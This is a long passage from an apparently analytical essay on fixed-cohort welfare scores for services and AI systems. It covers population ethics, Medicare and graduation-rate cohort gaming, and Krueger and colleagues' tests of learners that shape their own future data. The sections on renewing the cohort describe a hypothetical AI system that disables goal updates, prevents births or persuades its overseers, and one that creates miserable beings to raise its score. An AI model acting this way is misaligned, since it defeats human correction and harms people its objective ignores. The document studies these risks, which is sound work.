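- Raising Eve from 2 to 8 without affecting Dan is an improvement for Adler. S gives a tie.
- Dan at 8 and Eve at 2 is exactly as good for Adler as Dan at 2 and Eve at 8. S ranks Dan's higher level first.
- Moving two units from Dan at 8 to Eve at 2 plausibly makes things better for Adler, since it leaves them at 6 and 4. S falls.

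Adler also considers a version of the theory that does not compare existence with non-existence. It implies that one outcome can be better or worse than another only if someone who exists in both is better off in one of them. Adler rejects this as "too counterintuitive to be believed". S is more restrictive, since that person must also be on the list. A designer therefore cannot use Adler's defence of the narrow principle to justify a fixed cohort, even though S satisfies the principle.

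Adler's theory leads to what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that enough lives barely worth living are better than a smaller number of very good ones. If we start with ten people at level 8, we can add ninety at level 0, which on Adler's account is neither a gain nor a loss to them. We can then spread the total of 80 evenly, so that all hundred are at 0.8, and finally raise everyone to 1. By Adler's rules, the first step doesn't make things worse and the other two make them better, so a hundred people at level 1 are better than ten at level 8. The same reasoning works for lives that are barely worth living if there are enough of them. Adler accepts this conclusion, noting that some population ethicists no longer see it as a fatal flaw. S avoids it because extra people add nothing to the score.

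### Is the score only a measuring device?

A user of S could reply that none of this matters, because S only measures how certain people fared. Leaving other people out of the measurement doesn't imply that their welfare has no value, so someone who uses S can hold any theory of value.

This reply is correct for an audit, which does not rank possible worlds. If hospital managers want to know whether last year's patients did better than expected, S measures this, and they can weigh the result against whatever else they care about.

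The reply also succeeds if the actions under consideration cannot affect later beings. Suppose the full value of an outcome is n × S(x) + L(x), where L(x) is the total well-being of all later beings. Omitting L does not change the ranking if L is the same under every option, but it can reverse the ranking if L varies. With ten people in the cohort, a rise of 0.1 in S is worth one unit of well-being, so a fall of more than one unit in L would outweigh it.

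Valuing road safety falls between an audit and a complete objective. Broome points out that economists who value safety programmes count the people saved but not the descendants those people will have. That is accurate as a count of who was saved, but governments use the valuation to decide how much to spend. Leaving the descendants out of that decision treats their well-being as worth nothing, though Broome thinks it usually far exceeds that of the people saved.

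*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies the same restriction to the larger decision of whether to launch AI far more capable than humans. It counts only people who exist now, calls this a person-affecting perspective and leaves later generations for future work. In its simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if the launch does not kill everyone. If the probability that the launch kills everyone is x, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97%.

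Counting later beings would change that answer. Thornley gives an example in which humanity's survival leads to 10¹⁷ future lives of about 70 years each, or 875 million years for each of the eight billion people alive today. If those lives will happen unless the launch kills everyone, and their years count equally with ours, we add 875 million to both sides of Bostrom's inequality. It becomes (1 − x) × (1,400 + 875 million) > 40 + 875 million, and the acceptable risk falls from 97% to less than two in a million.

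Haggstrom, a critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, remarks on its "single-minded focus on people alive today". Bostrom is open about this restriction and warns in the preface to the online version that anyone deciding what would be best overall must consider other important factors too. The 97% therefore measures only part of the problem, and a government that launched because of that figure alone would be ignoring the rest.

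The measuring-device reply fails when S is the whole objective of a system that can affect later beings, because no one weighs the score against other things before the system acts. If a plan gives each cohort member a hundredth of a unit and lowers a million later beings from level 9 to level 1, the system will choose it over doing nothing, even if its designers believe that later beings matter.

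*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of AI risk and economic growth, concludes that a very powerful AI that maximises average well-being at each moment would prefer a small population, which could mean anything from birth control to killing. S removes the reward for killing members whose lives are worth living, but it would still favour preventing births whenever newcomers would use resources that could make members better off.

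Designers also have little reason to expect the system to correct the omission itself. Hibbard proves that an idealised agent with unlimited computing power will not choose to change its goal if it changes its own program only for a strict improvement. It evaluates any proposed change by the goal it already has. If that goal is S, a version of the system that gave weight to later beings could never score higher than the current one, and might score lower.

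Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, warns that designers may adopt a person-affecting view without noticing. If a system learns its goal by pooling the preferences of existing people, it may already have such a view built in, and perhaps a "dictatorship of the present". Eckersley also doubts that small systems are exempt, because software that helps a hospital allocate money and doctors' time already trades off the length and quality of people's lives and their fertility, and staff may follow its advice too readily. In such a hospital, a score that began as an audit can become the objective without anyone deciding that it should.

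A designer might still defend S as a statement of responsibility, in line with Parfit's point about parents. Broome also thinks the neutrality intuition may survive in this form, since a couple who could make the world better by having a child may do nothing wrong by declining. A hospital can reasonably put its own patients first, partly because other institutions look after other people. That defence weakens as a system gains power over everyone who comes later, because there may be nobody else who can protect them.

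## Does fixing the cohort remove the incentive to choose whom to serve?

Once the list closes, no arrival or departure can change the number that S divides by, so a service can no longer gain as it did under Drop and Add. That protection depends on four conditions:

- The service cannot influence who is on the list before it closes.
- Someone measures how every member is doing, including members who have left.
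- The numbers that stand for death and departure do not reward either.
- The evaluator can tell who counts as the same person as each member on the list.

Each condition can fail even in the ten-person example, where eight users are at level 6, two are at level 2 and S is 5.2.

### Selection before the freeze

Suppose the managers learn on Monday that the list will close on Friday. If they let the two worst-off users die on Thursday, the cohort has eight members and S is 48 / 8 = 6.0. If they let the same two people die on Saturday, the cohort has ten members and S is 48 / 10 = 4.8. The two users lose the same amount either way, but letting them die raises S by 0.8 before the list closes and lowers it by 0.4 afterward. Gentler methods would also raise S before Friday, such as persuading the two to sign up somewhere else. Later measurements will not correct the score, because the two users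 were never on the list.

Fixing the cohort as of a past date would prevent managers from choosing users to improve their scores, as with the timestamp for coherent extrapolated volition. But backdating is hard to repeat, because managers who have seen one backdated list will expect another and may start choosing their users with it in mind.

Scoring the cohort on its improvement since the freeze date, instead of its level, only changes which people are worth choosing. Suppose that, before the list closes, the service recruits ten people who are at level 2 because of a short illness and will be back at 6 within a year whatever anyone does. If the levels of the other ten members add up to 52 throughout, the cohort's average rises from (52 + 20) / 20 = 3.6 to (52 + 60) / 20 = 5.6, a gain of 2.0 that the service did nothing to produce.

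Deciding whether to join a scheme based on expected or past improvement is usually called *selection on slopes*. *Accountable Care Organization Efficiency on Entry and Shared Savings Bonuses* describes it in a US programme that rewards groups of doctors and hospitals for spending less than a target. The target originally depended on each group's past spending, carried forward at the national growth rate. This attracted groups with high costs, which had the most to cut, and let groups decide whether to join based on savings they expected or had already made.

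### Members who leave

Now suppose the list closes with all ten users on it, and the two worst-off then move to another service, where they stay at level 2. The correct score is still 5.2. If the evaluator loses touch with them and averages the other eight, the result is 6.0, the same as the served-population average under Drop. The service can then raise its score by pushing out unhappy members who are hard to trace, even though the list still has ten names.

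An evaluator who cannot trace leavers might give them all the same fixed score. The service's recorded score then rises when someone leaves who would have scored below that value by staying, and falls when the leaver would have scored above it. If the value is 0, the service has a reason to keep people who would do better elsewhere. If one of the users at level 2 moved to a better service and rose to 7, the true score would rise to 5.7, but the recorded score would fall to 5.0.

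Carrying forward each leaver's last known level removes the incentive to push out the two unhappy users, since they stay in the score at 2. But it creates an incentive to push out members who are about to decline. A member whose illness will bring them from level 6 to level 1 next year lowers the score by 0.5 if they stay, but not if they leave first. The only way to avoid all these incentives is to measure people after they leave, and someone other than the service should do it.

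### What number to give a death

With death scored as 0, S rises when a member whose level is below 0 dies. Suppose one of the two worst-off users is at −3 instead of 2. The total is 48 + 2 − 3 = 47, and S is 4.7. If that user dies, S rises to 5.0. The service could gain the same 0.3 by lifting the user from −3 to 0, but that might be much harder.

This is an incentive to kill, though not strictly a selection incentive, because the list still has ten names. If −3 really means a life worse than no life, death leaves the member no worse off, but that conclusion also relies on the −3 being accurate.

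A fixed-cohort score is more dangerous if it covers only a short period. Suppose a member is at −1 this year but would be at 6 in each of the next ten years. If that member dies now, S rises by 0.1 this year and falls by 0.6 in each of the next ten. The total over all eleven years falls by 5.9, but a manager whose bonus depends on this year's figure sees only the gain.

Hibbard's death rule avoids the problem because nothing on its scale is worse than death. A designer whose scale includes negative levels could get the same protection by scoring death at the bottom, say at −10. No death could then raise S. But S would be higher if a member were kept alive at −9 than if they were allowed to die, even if they were begging to die. The scale would also exaggerate the value of preventing ordinary deaths. Saving a user at level 2 would be worth 12 units instead of 2, so the service would take 1.4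 units from each of the eight users at level 6 to do it. A separate rule against causing deaths, applied regardless of its effect on S, would do less damage than a distorted scale.

### Who counts as the same person?

A name and a date of birth are usually enough to identify human users over a few years. They would not be enough for cohort members that a service could copy, such as AI systems, or for people it could change beyond recognition.

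Suppose the service copies one of the users at level 2. The original stays at 2 and the copy lives at 9. The list has one entry for the two of them, so the evaluator needs a rule for filling it in.

| Rule for the entry | Level entered | S | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 2 | 5.2 | nothing, since the copy is a later being |
| Best-off version | 9 | 5.9 | neglecting the original once a happy copy exists |
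| Average of all versions | 5.5 | 5.55 | making happy copies and deleting unhappy ones |
| Sum of all versions | 11 | 6.1 | making as many happy copies as possible |

Averaging the versions reintroduces the served-population average within a single entry. Summing them is worse because the divisor stays at ten, so each further copy at level 9 adds 0.9 to S, without limit.

Counting only the original is safest, but there may not be one. If the service saves a member to a file, deletes the running version and starts two new ones from the file, neither has a better claim to be the original. The evaluator could pick one, or could decide that the member has died, which would make S 5.0.

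Gradual change raises the same difficulty without any copying. A service might alter a discontented user's memories and tastes until someone at level 9 has the user's name. S is 5.9 if this person is still the member, and 5.0 if the member has in effect died. Philosophers have not agreed on a criterion of personal identity that would settle this, and a system that maximised S would favour whatever changes the evaluator's criterion allowed. Legal identity would be a workable test for most human services, but it would count the altered person as the same member. Hibbard's use of people's initial ratings avoids part of the problem, but S has to measure how members fare later.

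### The dispute over Medicare savings

The Medicare Shared Savings Program, which ran into selection on slopes, has also prompted a long argument about who leaves. Medicare is US public health insurance, mainly for older people. Under the programme, groups of doctors and hospitals called *accountable care organisations* are responsible for the total cost of their patients' care, and receive a bonus if average spending is far enough below the target. Each year Medicare reassigns patients, mostly to whichever organisation or practice provides most of their primary care. An organisation can therefore look cheaper because its expensive patients have left, or because the doctors who treat them have.

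In 2019 Adam Markovitz, Andrew Ryan and colleagues published a study of whether such departures explained the programme's apparent savings. They first compared patients in the programme with patients outside it, adjusting for differences between patients and local markets. Spending appeared to fall by $118 per patient per quarter. They then used the share of nearby clinicians who had joined the programme to predict whether each patient would be in it, and estimated savings from that prediction. If the method works, an organisation cannot improve the result by dropping a costly doctor. Markovitz and Ryan's *Response to “Spending Reductions in the Medicare Shared Savings Program”* summarises the new estimate as a rise in spending of $5 per quarter, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

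Two other findings supported the same conclusion. In the first comparison, patients in the programme also had fewer hip fractures, which a payment scheme is unlikely to prevent, so they may have been healthier to begin with. Clinicians at the 99th percentile of cost had a 30.4% chance of leaving the programme, compared with 13.8% for those at the median.

McWilliams, Zaslavsky and colleagues, in *Spending Reductions in the Medicare Shared Savings Program*, reject the conclusion. They object mainly to the starting figure, a fall of $118, which is about 5% of average spending and nearly five times the 1.1% found in earlier research. They say the model did not account for lasting differences between the organisations and other providers, so adding controls for individual patients and doctors corrected that error rather than revealing selection. In a model that holds each organisation's practices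 constant, the saving is $66 per quarter before those controls are added, and adding them changes it less and in no consistent direction.

McWilliams and colleagues also point out that the earlier studies used intention to treat. They kept each organisation's original practices in the analysis even if those practices later left, so dropping a costly practice could not create a saving. A patient who changes doctors can also change the local share, which weakens the prediction from nearby clinicians. That method also gives most weight to large hospital-based organisations, where previous studies had found no significant savings on average.

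Markovitz and Ryan answer that the earlier studies had reconstructed which patients belonged to each organisation instead of using Medicare's own assignments. Those studies might never have included the high-risk patients who left. In another check, Markovitz and Ryan kept each patient in the programme group from the first time Medicare assigned them to an organisation until the end of the study, whoever treated them later. Spending rose by $11 per quarter (95% confidence interval −$13 to $36).

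This check resembles a fixed cohort, except that people can keep joining. McWilliams, Hatfield and colleagues (2019), in a working paper also called *Spending Reductions in the Medicare Shared Savings Program*, argue that this difference hides savings, because sicker patients change providers more often and so tend to accumulate in a group that people can enter but never leave.

The working paper also has the best evidence on departures. Among patients in the programme, 22.4% of those in the highest-risk tenth had left their organisation a year later, compared with 15.3% of those in the second-lowest tenth. In large practices outside the programme, the figures were 22.3% and 15.2%. Doctors with sicker patients were also more likely to leave, both inside and outside the programme. High departure rates among costly patients or doctors are therefore weak evidence that organisations were pushing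 them out, although some may have done so.

McWilliams and colleagues held each organisation's providers constant and estimated that annual savings by 2015 had reached $302 per patient for organisations that joined in 2012 and $139 for those that joined in 2013. Savings for those that joined in 2014 were small and not statistically significant. The researchers also tried a closed list of patients, assigning people to providers by their visits in 2009 and keeping them there. They found broadly similar savings this way, but they also found spending increases among practices that had not joined the programme, where there should have been no effect.

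Scoring a service on a closed list of patients creates further difficulties. Some patients were assigned in 2009 to a group that later joined the programme. Of those still eligible for assignment in 2015, only two-thirds were with a participating group that year. The other third would still count towards the score of a service that no longer treated them. Patients also get sicker with age. Between 2009 and 2015, annual spending per patient rose by 4.2% in samples drawn afresh each year, but by 26.4% among patients who remained alive, enrolled and assignable throughout. If S measured health, ageing could lower it even while the service was improving.

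Later estimates have not settled the argument. *Estimated Savings From the Medicare Shared Savings Program* (Ryan and Markovitz, 2023) puts Medicare's net loss from 2013 to 2021 at $775 million to $2.063 billion. Spending may still have fallen somewhat, because the calculation also includes the bonuses. *Budgetary Impact of the Medicare Shared Savings Program on Traditional Medicare* relies on newer research by Bond and colleagues, who found that organisations cut spending by 1.2–1.9% in their third year and by 3.5–4.8% in their sixth.

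For fixed-cohort scoring, the dispute is mostly useful for understanding measurement. Researchers fixed the lists of doctors or patients afterwards, while Medicare kept paying bonuses for a changing population, so the results can't show how an organisation would behave if its income depended on a closed list of patients.

### Graduation rates and the transfer loophole

American high schools come closer to that test. Since 2010 the federal government has required states to report an *adjusted cohort graduation rate*. The cohort is all the students who start ninth grade for the first time in the same year, usually at about 14. The rate is the share who earn a regular diploma within four years. Students who drop out stay in the denominator, so a school cannot raise its rate by letting them go.

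The cohort in an adjusted cohort graduation rate is only partly fixed, however. States add students who transfer in and remove those who transfer out, emigrate or die, according to the U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *Calculating and Reporting Graduation Rates in California* (2018). If 80 out of 100 students graduate, the rate is 80%. If the school then records five of the 20 dropouts as transfers, the rate rises to 80 / 95, or 84.2%. The death of a student who would not have graduated also raises the rate.

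Chicago's official graduation rate had the same weakness. Connecticut Public's *Admitting Dropouts Were Miscounted, Chicago Lowers Graduation Rates* (2015) reports that, from 2011, 25 of the city's high schools had recorded at least 2,200 dropouts as students who had left the district. More than 1,000 of them were recorded as moving out of town or to private schools but were attending the district's own alternative schools. After a recount, the district lowered its 2014 rate from 69.4% to 66.3%. According to WBEZ's *CPS lowers graduation rate after errors found*, it also lowered the rate for every year back to 2011 by two to three points.

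Some of the miscoding was deliberate. WTTW's *CPS Inspector General Report Highlights ‘Misclassification Scheme’* describes one school that recorded 3,455 transfers between 2009 and 2014, more than 1,320 of them to homeschooling. The district's inspector general found no evidence that any of those students were homeschooled. The former principal said the aim was to protect the school's attendance figures, so the graduation rate was not the only motive. The district replied that nothing showed the practice was widespread, and that the school accounted for more than a third of the district's homeschool exits in 2013–14.

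In California, the mistakes came largely from the state's own rules. The federal audit found that the state had removed 42,352 students from the cohort due to graduate in 2014, and that 10,543 of those removals broke federal rules. Nearly all of these 10,543 students had moved to adult education, and the rest to community college. California had also counted 1,849 students with other qualifications as graduates. Correcting both errors would have lowered its reported rate of 81.0% by about two points, roughly 1.7 of them from the removals. California said it had followed the federal guidance in good faith, so these figures are not evidence that schools were cheating.

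The auditors also checked 110 removals at three local bodies and found that 64 lacked the required paperwork. California objected, correctly, that these students may still have transferred, but nobody could tell from the files whether they belonged in the denominator.

In *Is the Rise of High School Graduation Rates Real?*, Harris, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied what happened when the government began to hold schools responsible for graduation. Louisiana schools choose the code that explains why a student left, and the state finds it hard to verify the codes for transfers to other states, private schools and homeschooling. Schools under pressure used these codes somewhat more, but the effect was far too small to explain the rise in graduation rates. A national household survey, in which schools cannot change who is counted in the denominator, also shows high-school completion rising by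 about ten points between 2000 and 2016. Harris and colleagues conclude that much of the national improvement was real, though individual schools could still distort their own figures.

These cases show that schools sometimes exploit the rules that let them remove students from a partly fixed cohort. They cannot show how schools would behave if no student could be removed, or how much more selection there would have been under an ordinary average. Chicago's inspector general recommended that someone outside the individual school, with no incentive to falsify the record, approve each homeschool transfer. A strict fixed cohort would go further and keep every student in the denominator, but someone would then have to find out whether those who moved away had graduated.

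Even when the cohort list is perfect, schools can still manipulate the numerator, the number of students counted as graduates. Harris and colleagues found that Louisiana schools under threat of sanctions increased the share of students retaking failed courses by four to five percentage points, probably often through quick "credit recovery" programmes. The federal auditors looked at 24 California students who were still taking classes after the August 2014 deadline for graduating with their cohort. The Los Angeles Unified school district had given 12 of them graduation dates in May or June.

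## What happens when the cohort has to be renewed?

A list that closes once suits a five-year trial, but a service or AI system meant to run for a century will outlive everyone on it. Suppose one member of the ten-person cohort dies every five years. After forty-five years one member is left, and any small gain for that person raises S, however much it harms everyone else the service now looks after. Five years later the last member has died, every entry is 0 and S can never change again. Maximising S then gives a system no reason to run the service well rather than run it badly or shut it down.

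An evaluator can renew the cohort by freezing a new list from time to time. But today's decisions then affect who will be on the next list, so a system that plans ahead has a reason to shape it. Managers face the same temptation before a single freeze, but with repeated renewals it continues for as long as the lists are renewed.

### The ten-person example over several periods

Suppose the evaluator scores the service once per period. Within a period, the list is fixed and death counts as 0. At the end of the period, the evaluator removes the dead and enrols everyone the service is then serving. The service acts once, at the start, and has the resources for only one option. The table includes a new option, *Replace*, in which the service lets all ten users die and creates ten new beings at level 9.

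| Option | First period | Each later period | Total over two periods | Total over four periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.2 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 20.8 |
| Help | 5.6 | 5.6 | 11.2 | 22.4 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 6.0 | 10.8 | 22.8 |
| Add | 5.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 26.5 |
| Replace | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 27.0 |

A system that maximizes only the current score picks Help, but one that maximizes the sum over two periods picks Add, because the ten newcomers raise the average once they join the list. The later period needs little weight for this to happen. If its weight is g, Add scores 5.2 + 7.1g and Help scores 5.6 + 5.6g, so Add wins whenever g is above about 0.27.

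Add harms nobody, and people who value happy lives may welcome it. But it scores better only because the newcomers are above average. If they would live at level 5 instead of 9, enrolling them would lower the average from 5.2 to 5.1, and the system would give a higher score if they never existed, even though their lives would be well worth living. Renewing the cohort therefore brings back the average view after a delay of one period.

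Over four periods, Drop overtakes Help, and Replace overtakes every other option. The essay *Repugnance and replacement* points out that many theories, including some person-affecting views, accept in principle that it can be right to kill people and replace them with far better-off beings. Presentism does not accept this. Scoring by a cohort that never changes also protects against it, because Replace would leave the score at 0 forever, but renewing the cohort removes that protection.

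Keeping the dead on the list permanently would prevent Drop and Replace from ever overtaking doing nothing. Drop would score 4.8 in every period, and Replace would score 0 and then 90 / 20 = 4.5. Add would still win, and as the zeros for dead members built up, the service could improve its score by creating people with worse and worse lives. Suppose the ten original members have died and ten successors live at an average of 5.2. The average over all twenty is 2.6, so creating ten more people at level 3 raises it to 82 / 30, or about 2.7. Before any deaths, the same newcomers would have lowered it from 5.2 to 4.1.

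### Hibbard on updating the list

Hibbard's formula averages the ratings of a set of people, D, who exist when the system starts to act. Hibbard considers updating both the members' values and the membership, arguing that letting a system's goal change is risky but that keeping a goal that no longer fits humanity is riskier. People will want to become richer, more intelligent and better educated, and their values will change as they do. They would then see AI systems running the world to serve their old values as a catastrophe, much as people today would not want to live by the prejudices of past centuries.

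The system can relearn values by observing people, but Hibbard's equations contain no rule for who should join D. Hibbard suggests that the existing members decide by consensus at each step who counts as human. The aim is to admit beings created in new ways who deserve to have their values represented.

This gives the decision to people instead of the system, but the system may still influence them. If contented newcomers would raise its score, it could create beings who are easy to satisfy and easy to like. The members also have interests of their own. In a plain average over ten people, each has a tenth of the influence, and admitting ten newcomers halves that. If consensus means unanimity, one objector can keep everyone out. If a majority is enough, it could admit only those likely to agree with it.

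### Would the system resist an update?

Hibbard acknowledges that the designers build periodic redefinition of the goal into the system "without regard to its optimality" under the goal the system has at the time. Hibbard's proof that an idealised agent will not choose to change its own goal therefore does not apply, because it covers only changes that the agent selects as actions.

A system may still be able to influence an update it does not choose. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on how it values the future.

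A system can plan by adding up all the scores it will receive, each based on the list in force at the time. This calculation favoured Add. Such a system has no general reason to resist renewal, because it can raise its total by enrolling the right people. Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that has several possible goals and weights them according to its experience, and Hibbard observes that this is mathematically the same as having a single goal that never changes. Similarly, once a rule determines who joins the list after any given course of events, the whole series of scores becomes one fixed function of what happens. The system can raise the value of that function by changing who joins as well as by helping members.

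Hibbard's own equations evaluate the entire future by the people and values at the time of planning. Add then scores 5.2 in both periods, and Help wins with 11.2. This removes the reward for creating future members, but it gives the system a reason to prevent renewal. Suppose ten newcomers are about to join, and the system will then take one unit from each original member to give two units to each newcomer. This raises the average on the new list by half a unit but lowers the average on today's list by a whole unit. A system that foresaw this would give up anything less than one unit of today's score to stop it. It might disable the update, prevent the births or persuade the members to vote against the newcomers.

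Hibbard calls this kind of mismatch an inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition, and proposes avoiding it with a system that models itself. A system that did not know about the update would have no reason to resist it, but a good enough predictor would probably notice that updates keep happening.

A system whose objective covers only the current period would have no reason to influence or block the next list. It would also have no reason to prevent an illness that a member will get next year. Even if designers accept that drawback, they still have to build a system that actually ignores later periods.

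### Can training keep a system short-sighted?

Designers can easily tell a learning system to ignore future rewards by giving them a weight of zero. To find out whether this is enough, Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tests. In each, a system can give up some performance now to make its future easier, and it passes if it doesn't do so.

In the prediction test, the system guesses two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so zero is the best guess for both. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next round. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next round easier.

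The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the system plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round than cooperating, but it lowers the next round's reward by a whole point. The designers want the system to consider only the present reward, so it passes by defecting. Defecting is like choosing Help in the ten-person example, and cooperating is like choosing Add.

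Systems trained by ordinary methods almost always passed. Under *population-based training*, the outer loop described earlier, learners often failed both tests when populations were large and the weakest fifth was replaced frequently. Their individual training still gave future rewards no weight, but the loop was selecting learners that had benefited from their own earlier sacrifices.

Some learners failed even when the loop ran after every step, so a longer time horizon cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the loop also detects a correlation, because a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time and is collecting the benefit. As evidence, they ran Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each move from past rewards, without any outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time. They had to choose the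 starting conditions carefully to get this result; otherwise, the system always learned to defect.

Their simulated news recommender had ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who liked the top article became more likely to return, and seeing an article always increased their interest in its topic. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, the outer loop made predictions accurate sooner, but the user base and the users' interests also changed faster. Typically, only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps. The loop increased these changes only among learners with more than 60% accuracy, and reduced them among less accurate learners. This suggests that only fairly capable systems pick up the incentive.

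The researchers built these changes into the simulation, so it cannot show how often real recommenders drive users away. The pattern also depended on the user base changing faster than individual interests. Still, an evaluator who renews a cohort cannot assume that a system will ignore the next cohort just because the system's stated goal covers only the current one.

Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves learners between parallel copies of the environment, so the benefit of one learner's sacrifice goes to whichever learner arrives next. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although learners in small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, Q-learning no longer settled on cooperation in any run.

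In the news simulation, context swapping had no significant effect on how much the users changed. The researchers think the method is unsuitable because the copies become different over time, and the best recommendations in one may not be the best in another. The equivalent for a renewed cohort would be to rotate managers or AI systems between services, so that none benefits from a list it helped to shape. Real services are probably more like the news simulation, since each has its own users and problems.

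Papers from 2026 treat changes of this kind as routine. *Inherit4Rec* (2026), on scaling up recommendation models, describes industrial recommenders as continually retrained while their user populations and items keep changing. In *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) point out that a recommender's training data partly reflects its own past choices, so tests on that data are a poor guide to live performance. Their training method did better than a standard one when the data shifted and about equally well when it did not. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) extends the concern to language models, whose users change how they write prompts as they learn what works. These papers are about measuring or coping with change, whereas Krueger and colleagues asked when a system will learn to cause it.

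### Choices that leave everyone worse off

When the list changes, a series of choices that each look sensible can also lead to a bad result. Shah (2022), in *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped*, raises this problem for the intuition of neutrality, using three outcomes like those in Cara's case. Alice never exists in World 1, is slightly happy in World 2, and is very happy in World 3. Someone with this intuition would accept a cent to move from World 1 to World 2, since they consider adding Alice neutral. They would then pay a dollar to move to World 3, since it is better for her, and accept another cent to return to World 1, where they would be 98 cents poorer than when they started.

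Elliott Thornley replied in the comments that the standard person-affecting theories avoid this trap. Presentists, for example, will not pay the dollar, because Alice does not exist yet. A cohort that is never renewed avoids it for the same reason. But another commenter, MichaelStJules, noted that presentists will pay if the offer comes after Alice's birth. A service that has enrolled her by then will also pay. It will refuse the last trade, which would now mean killing a member, and finish 99 cents down. That is worse for the original members than if Alice had never existed.

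MichaelStJules's remedy is for anyone who expects the second offer to turn down the first. This method, called *backward induction*, means working out what one would choose later and taking that into account now, but it can still leave everyone worse off.

Suppose Alice is the only member today, and Bob will be born next year whatever happens. The service can decide now how both their lives will go, or wait to decide until Bob has joined the list.

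| Choice | Alice | Bob | Score on today's list | Score after Bob joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle now | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, then favour Bob | 1 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Wait, then share | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Once Bob is on the list, the service will favour him, because that gives an average of 4 and sharing gives only 3. Today only Alice counts, and waiting would leave her at 1, so the service settles now. Both end up at 2 when sharing would have given them 3 each. With a fixed list, the service would have waited, then shared if Bob was never included or favoured him if he was included from the start. Only the changing list leads to an outcome that is worse for both than sharing.

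Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, constructs cases like this against actualism, which counts only people who will in fact exist. In one case, an agent can leave Alice alone in the world at welfare level 2 or go on to a second choice, between creating Bob at 7 with Alice at 1 and leaving Alice alone at 3. If the agent went on, it would create Bob, who would then count. The agent foresees this and stops at the first choice, so Alice gets 2 when she could have had 3.

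One possible reply is that an agent should follow the best plan available, without asking whether it would later abandon that plan. This solves the case above but fails in another of Gustafsson's cases, which has three choices. An agent who takes the recommended option at every step ends up with an outcome where only Alice exists, with welfare −1, when it could have reached one where only Alice exists, with welfare 1. Thornley raises a related problem for wide person-affecting views in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*.

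Critics also find backward induction itself unreasonable. Commenting on Shah's post, Ben Millwood objects to a theory whose verdict changes just because time has passed. Someone whose decision depended on whether Alice had been born yet might have to phone the hospital to find out what to do. With a renewed cohort, the decision could depend on something even less important, such as the date an administrator updates the list.

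Adelstein (2024), in *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry*, adds that it is irrational to reject a good option because it would make another good option available. Suppose one button gives an existing person 10 units of well-being and creates a happy person. It also unlocks a second button, which cancels the 10 units and gives the new person far more. A rival button gives existing people only 8 units and unlocks nothing. Someone who reasons backwards and cares only about existing people will choose the 8, because they know they would press the second button once the new person existed.

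MichaelStJules defends this kind of caution with the example of a person who would like a child but not the hard work of being a good parent. They know that once the child existed, they ought to do that work, and they would rather have no child than do it. If they stay childless, they miss the easy parenthood they would have liked best, but there is no child to complain. This is a good reply when the newcomer's existence depends on the choice, but it does not help with Bob, who will exist anyway and gets 2 instead of 3.

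The service could avoid that loss by promising today to share, and keeping the promise after Bob joins. But if the old list's plans always bind the new one, renewing the list achieves nothing. Here the service need only promise that renewal will never leave an existing member with less than they could have had if the service had settled matters beforehand. Alice would then be sure of at least 2, which rules out favouring Bob at her expense, so the service could safely wait and share. Bob would get 3 when he could have had 7, and both the total and average views would count that as the worse outcome.

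## What does the score say about creating happy or miserable beings?

Scoring a fixed cohort gives no weight to anyone born after the freeze date, whether they live well or badly. Many people would agree that there is no moral reason to have a child just because the child would be happy, but they see a strong reason not to have a child whose life would be so full of suffering that it was not worth living. This is the *procreative asymmetry*. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, traces it to a 1967 article by the philosopher Jan Narveson. Thornley quotes Narveson's later slogan, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

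Here, as in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, "happy" people have lives worth living and "miserable" people do not. On the scale used for S, happy lives are above 0 and miserable lives are below 0.

The asymmetry can be a claim about what people have reason to do or about which outcomes are better. Frick defends both versions and derives the second from the first. In the second version, creating a miserable life makes the world worse, but creating a happy one does not make it better. This version is easier to compare with S, because S ranks outcomes.

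S is likewise neutral about creating happy lives, since creating ten beings at level 9 leaves the score at 5.2. But creating ten beings at −9 also leaves it at 5.2, as long as no cohort member gains or loses. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Person-Affecting or Suffering-Focused?* reverses Narveson's slogan to show how odd this is: "We are against making people miserable, not against making miserable people." The essay criticises views that give no weight to anyone whose existence depends on our choice. S goes further and excludes later beings even if they will exist whatever anyone does.

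### Ten beings at −9

The tie ends if the miserable beings are useful to the cohort, because creating them then scores higher. Suppose the service can create ten beings with a welfare of −9 and put them to work, and their work raises each cohort member's welfare by 0.1.

| Option | Members' total | Later beings' total | Overall total | Fixed-cohort score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 52 | 0 | 52 | 5.2 |
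| Create ten beings at −9 | 53 | −90 | −37 | 5.3 |

A system that maximises S will create them. It would still do so if there were ten thousand of them, or if they lived at −900, because S does not count their suffering. On the total view, the members would have to gain 90 units between them, or 9 each, for creating the ten beings to be as good as doing nothing. The plan is also worse than doing nothing on the average view, since average well-being falls from 5.2 to −1.85.

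If the service counted the new beings as users, the served-population average would also fall to −1.85, and closing the list would make the score worse at detecting harm than the measure it replaced. But a service might well treat the beings as equipment, in which case its served-population average would rise to 5.3 along with S.

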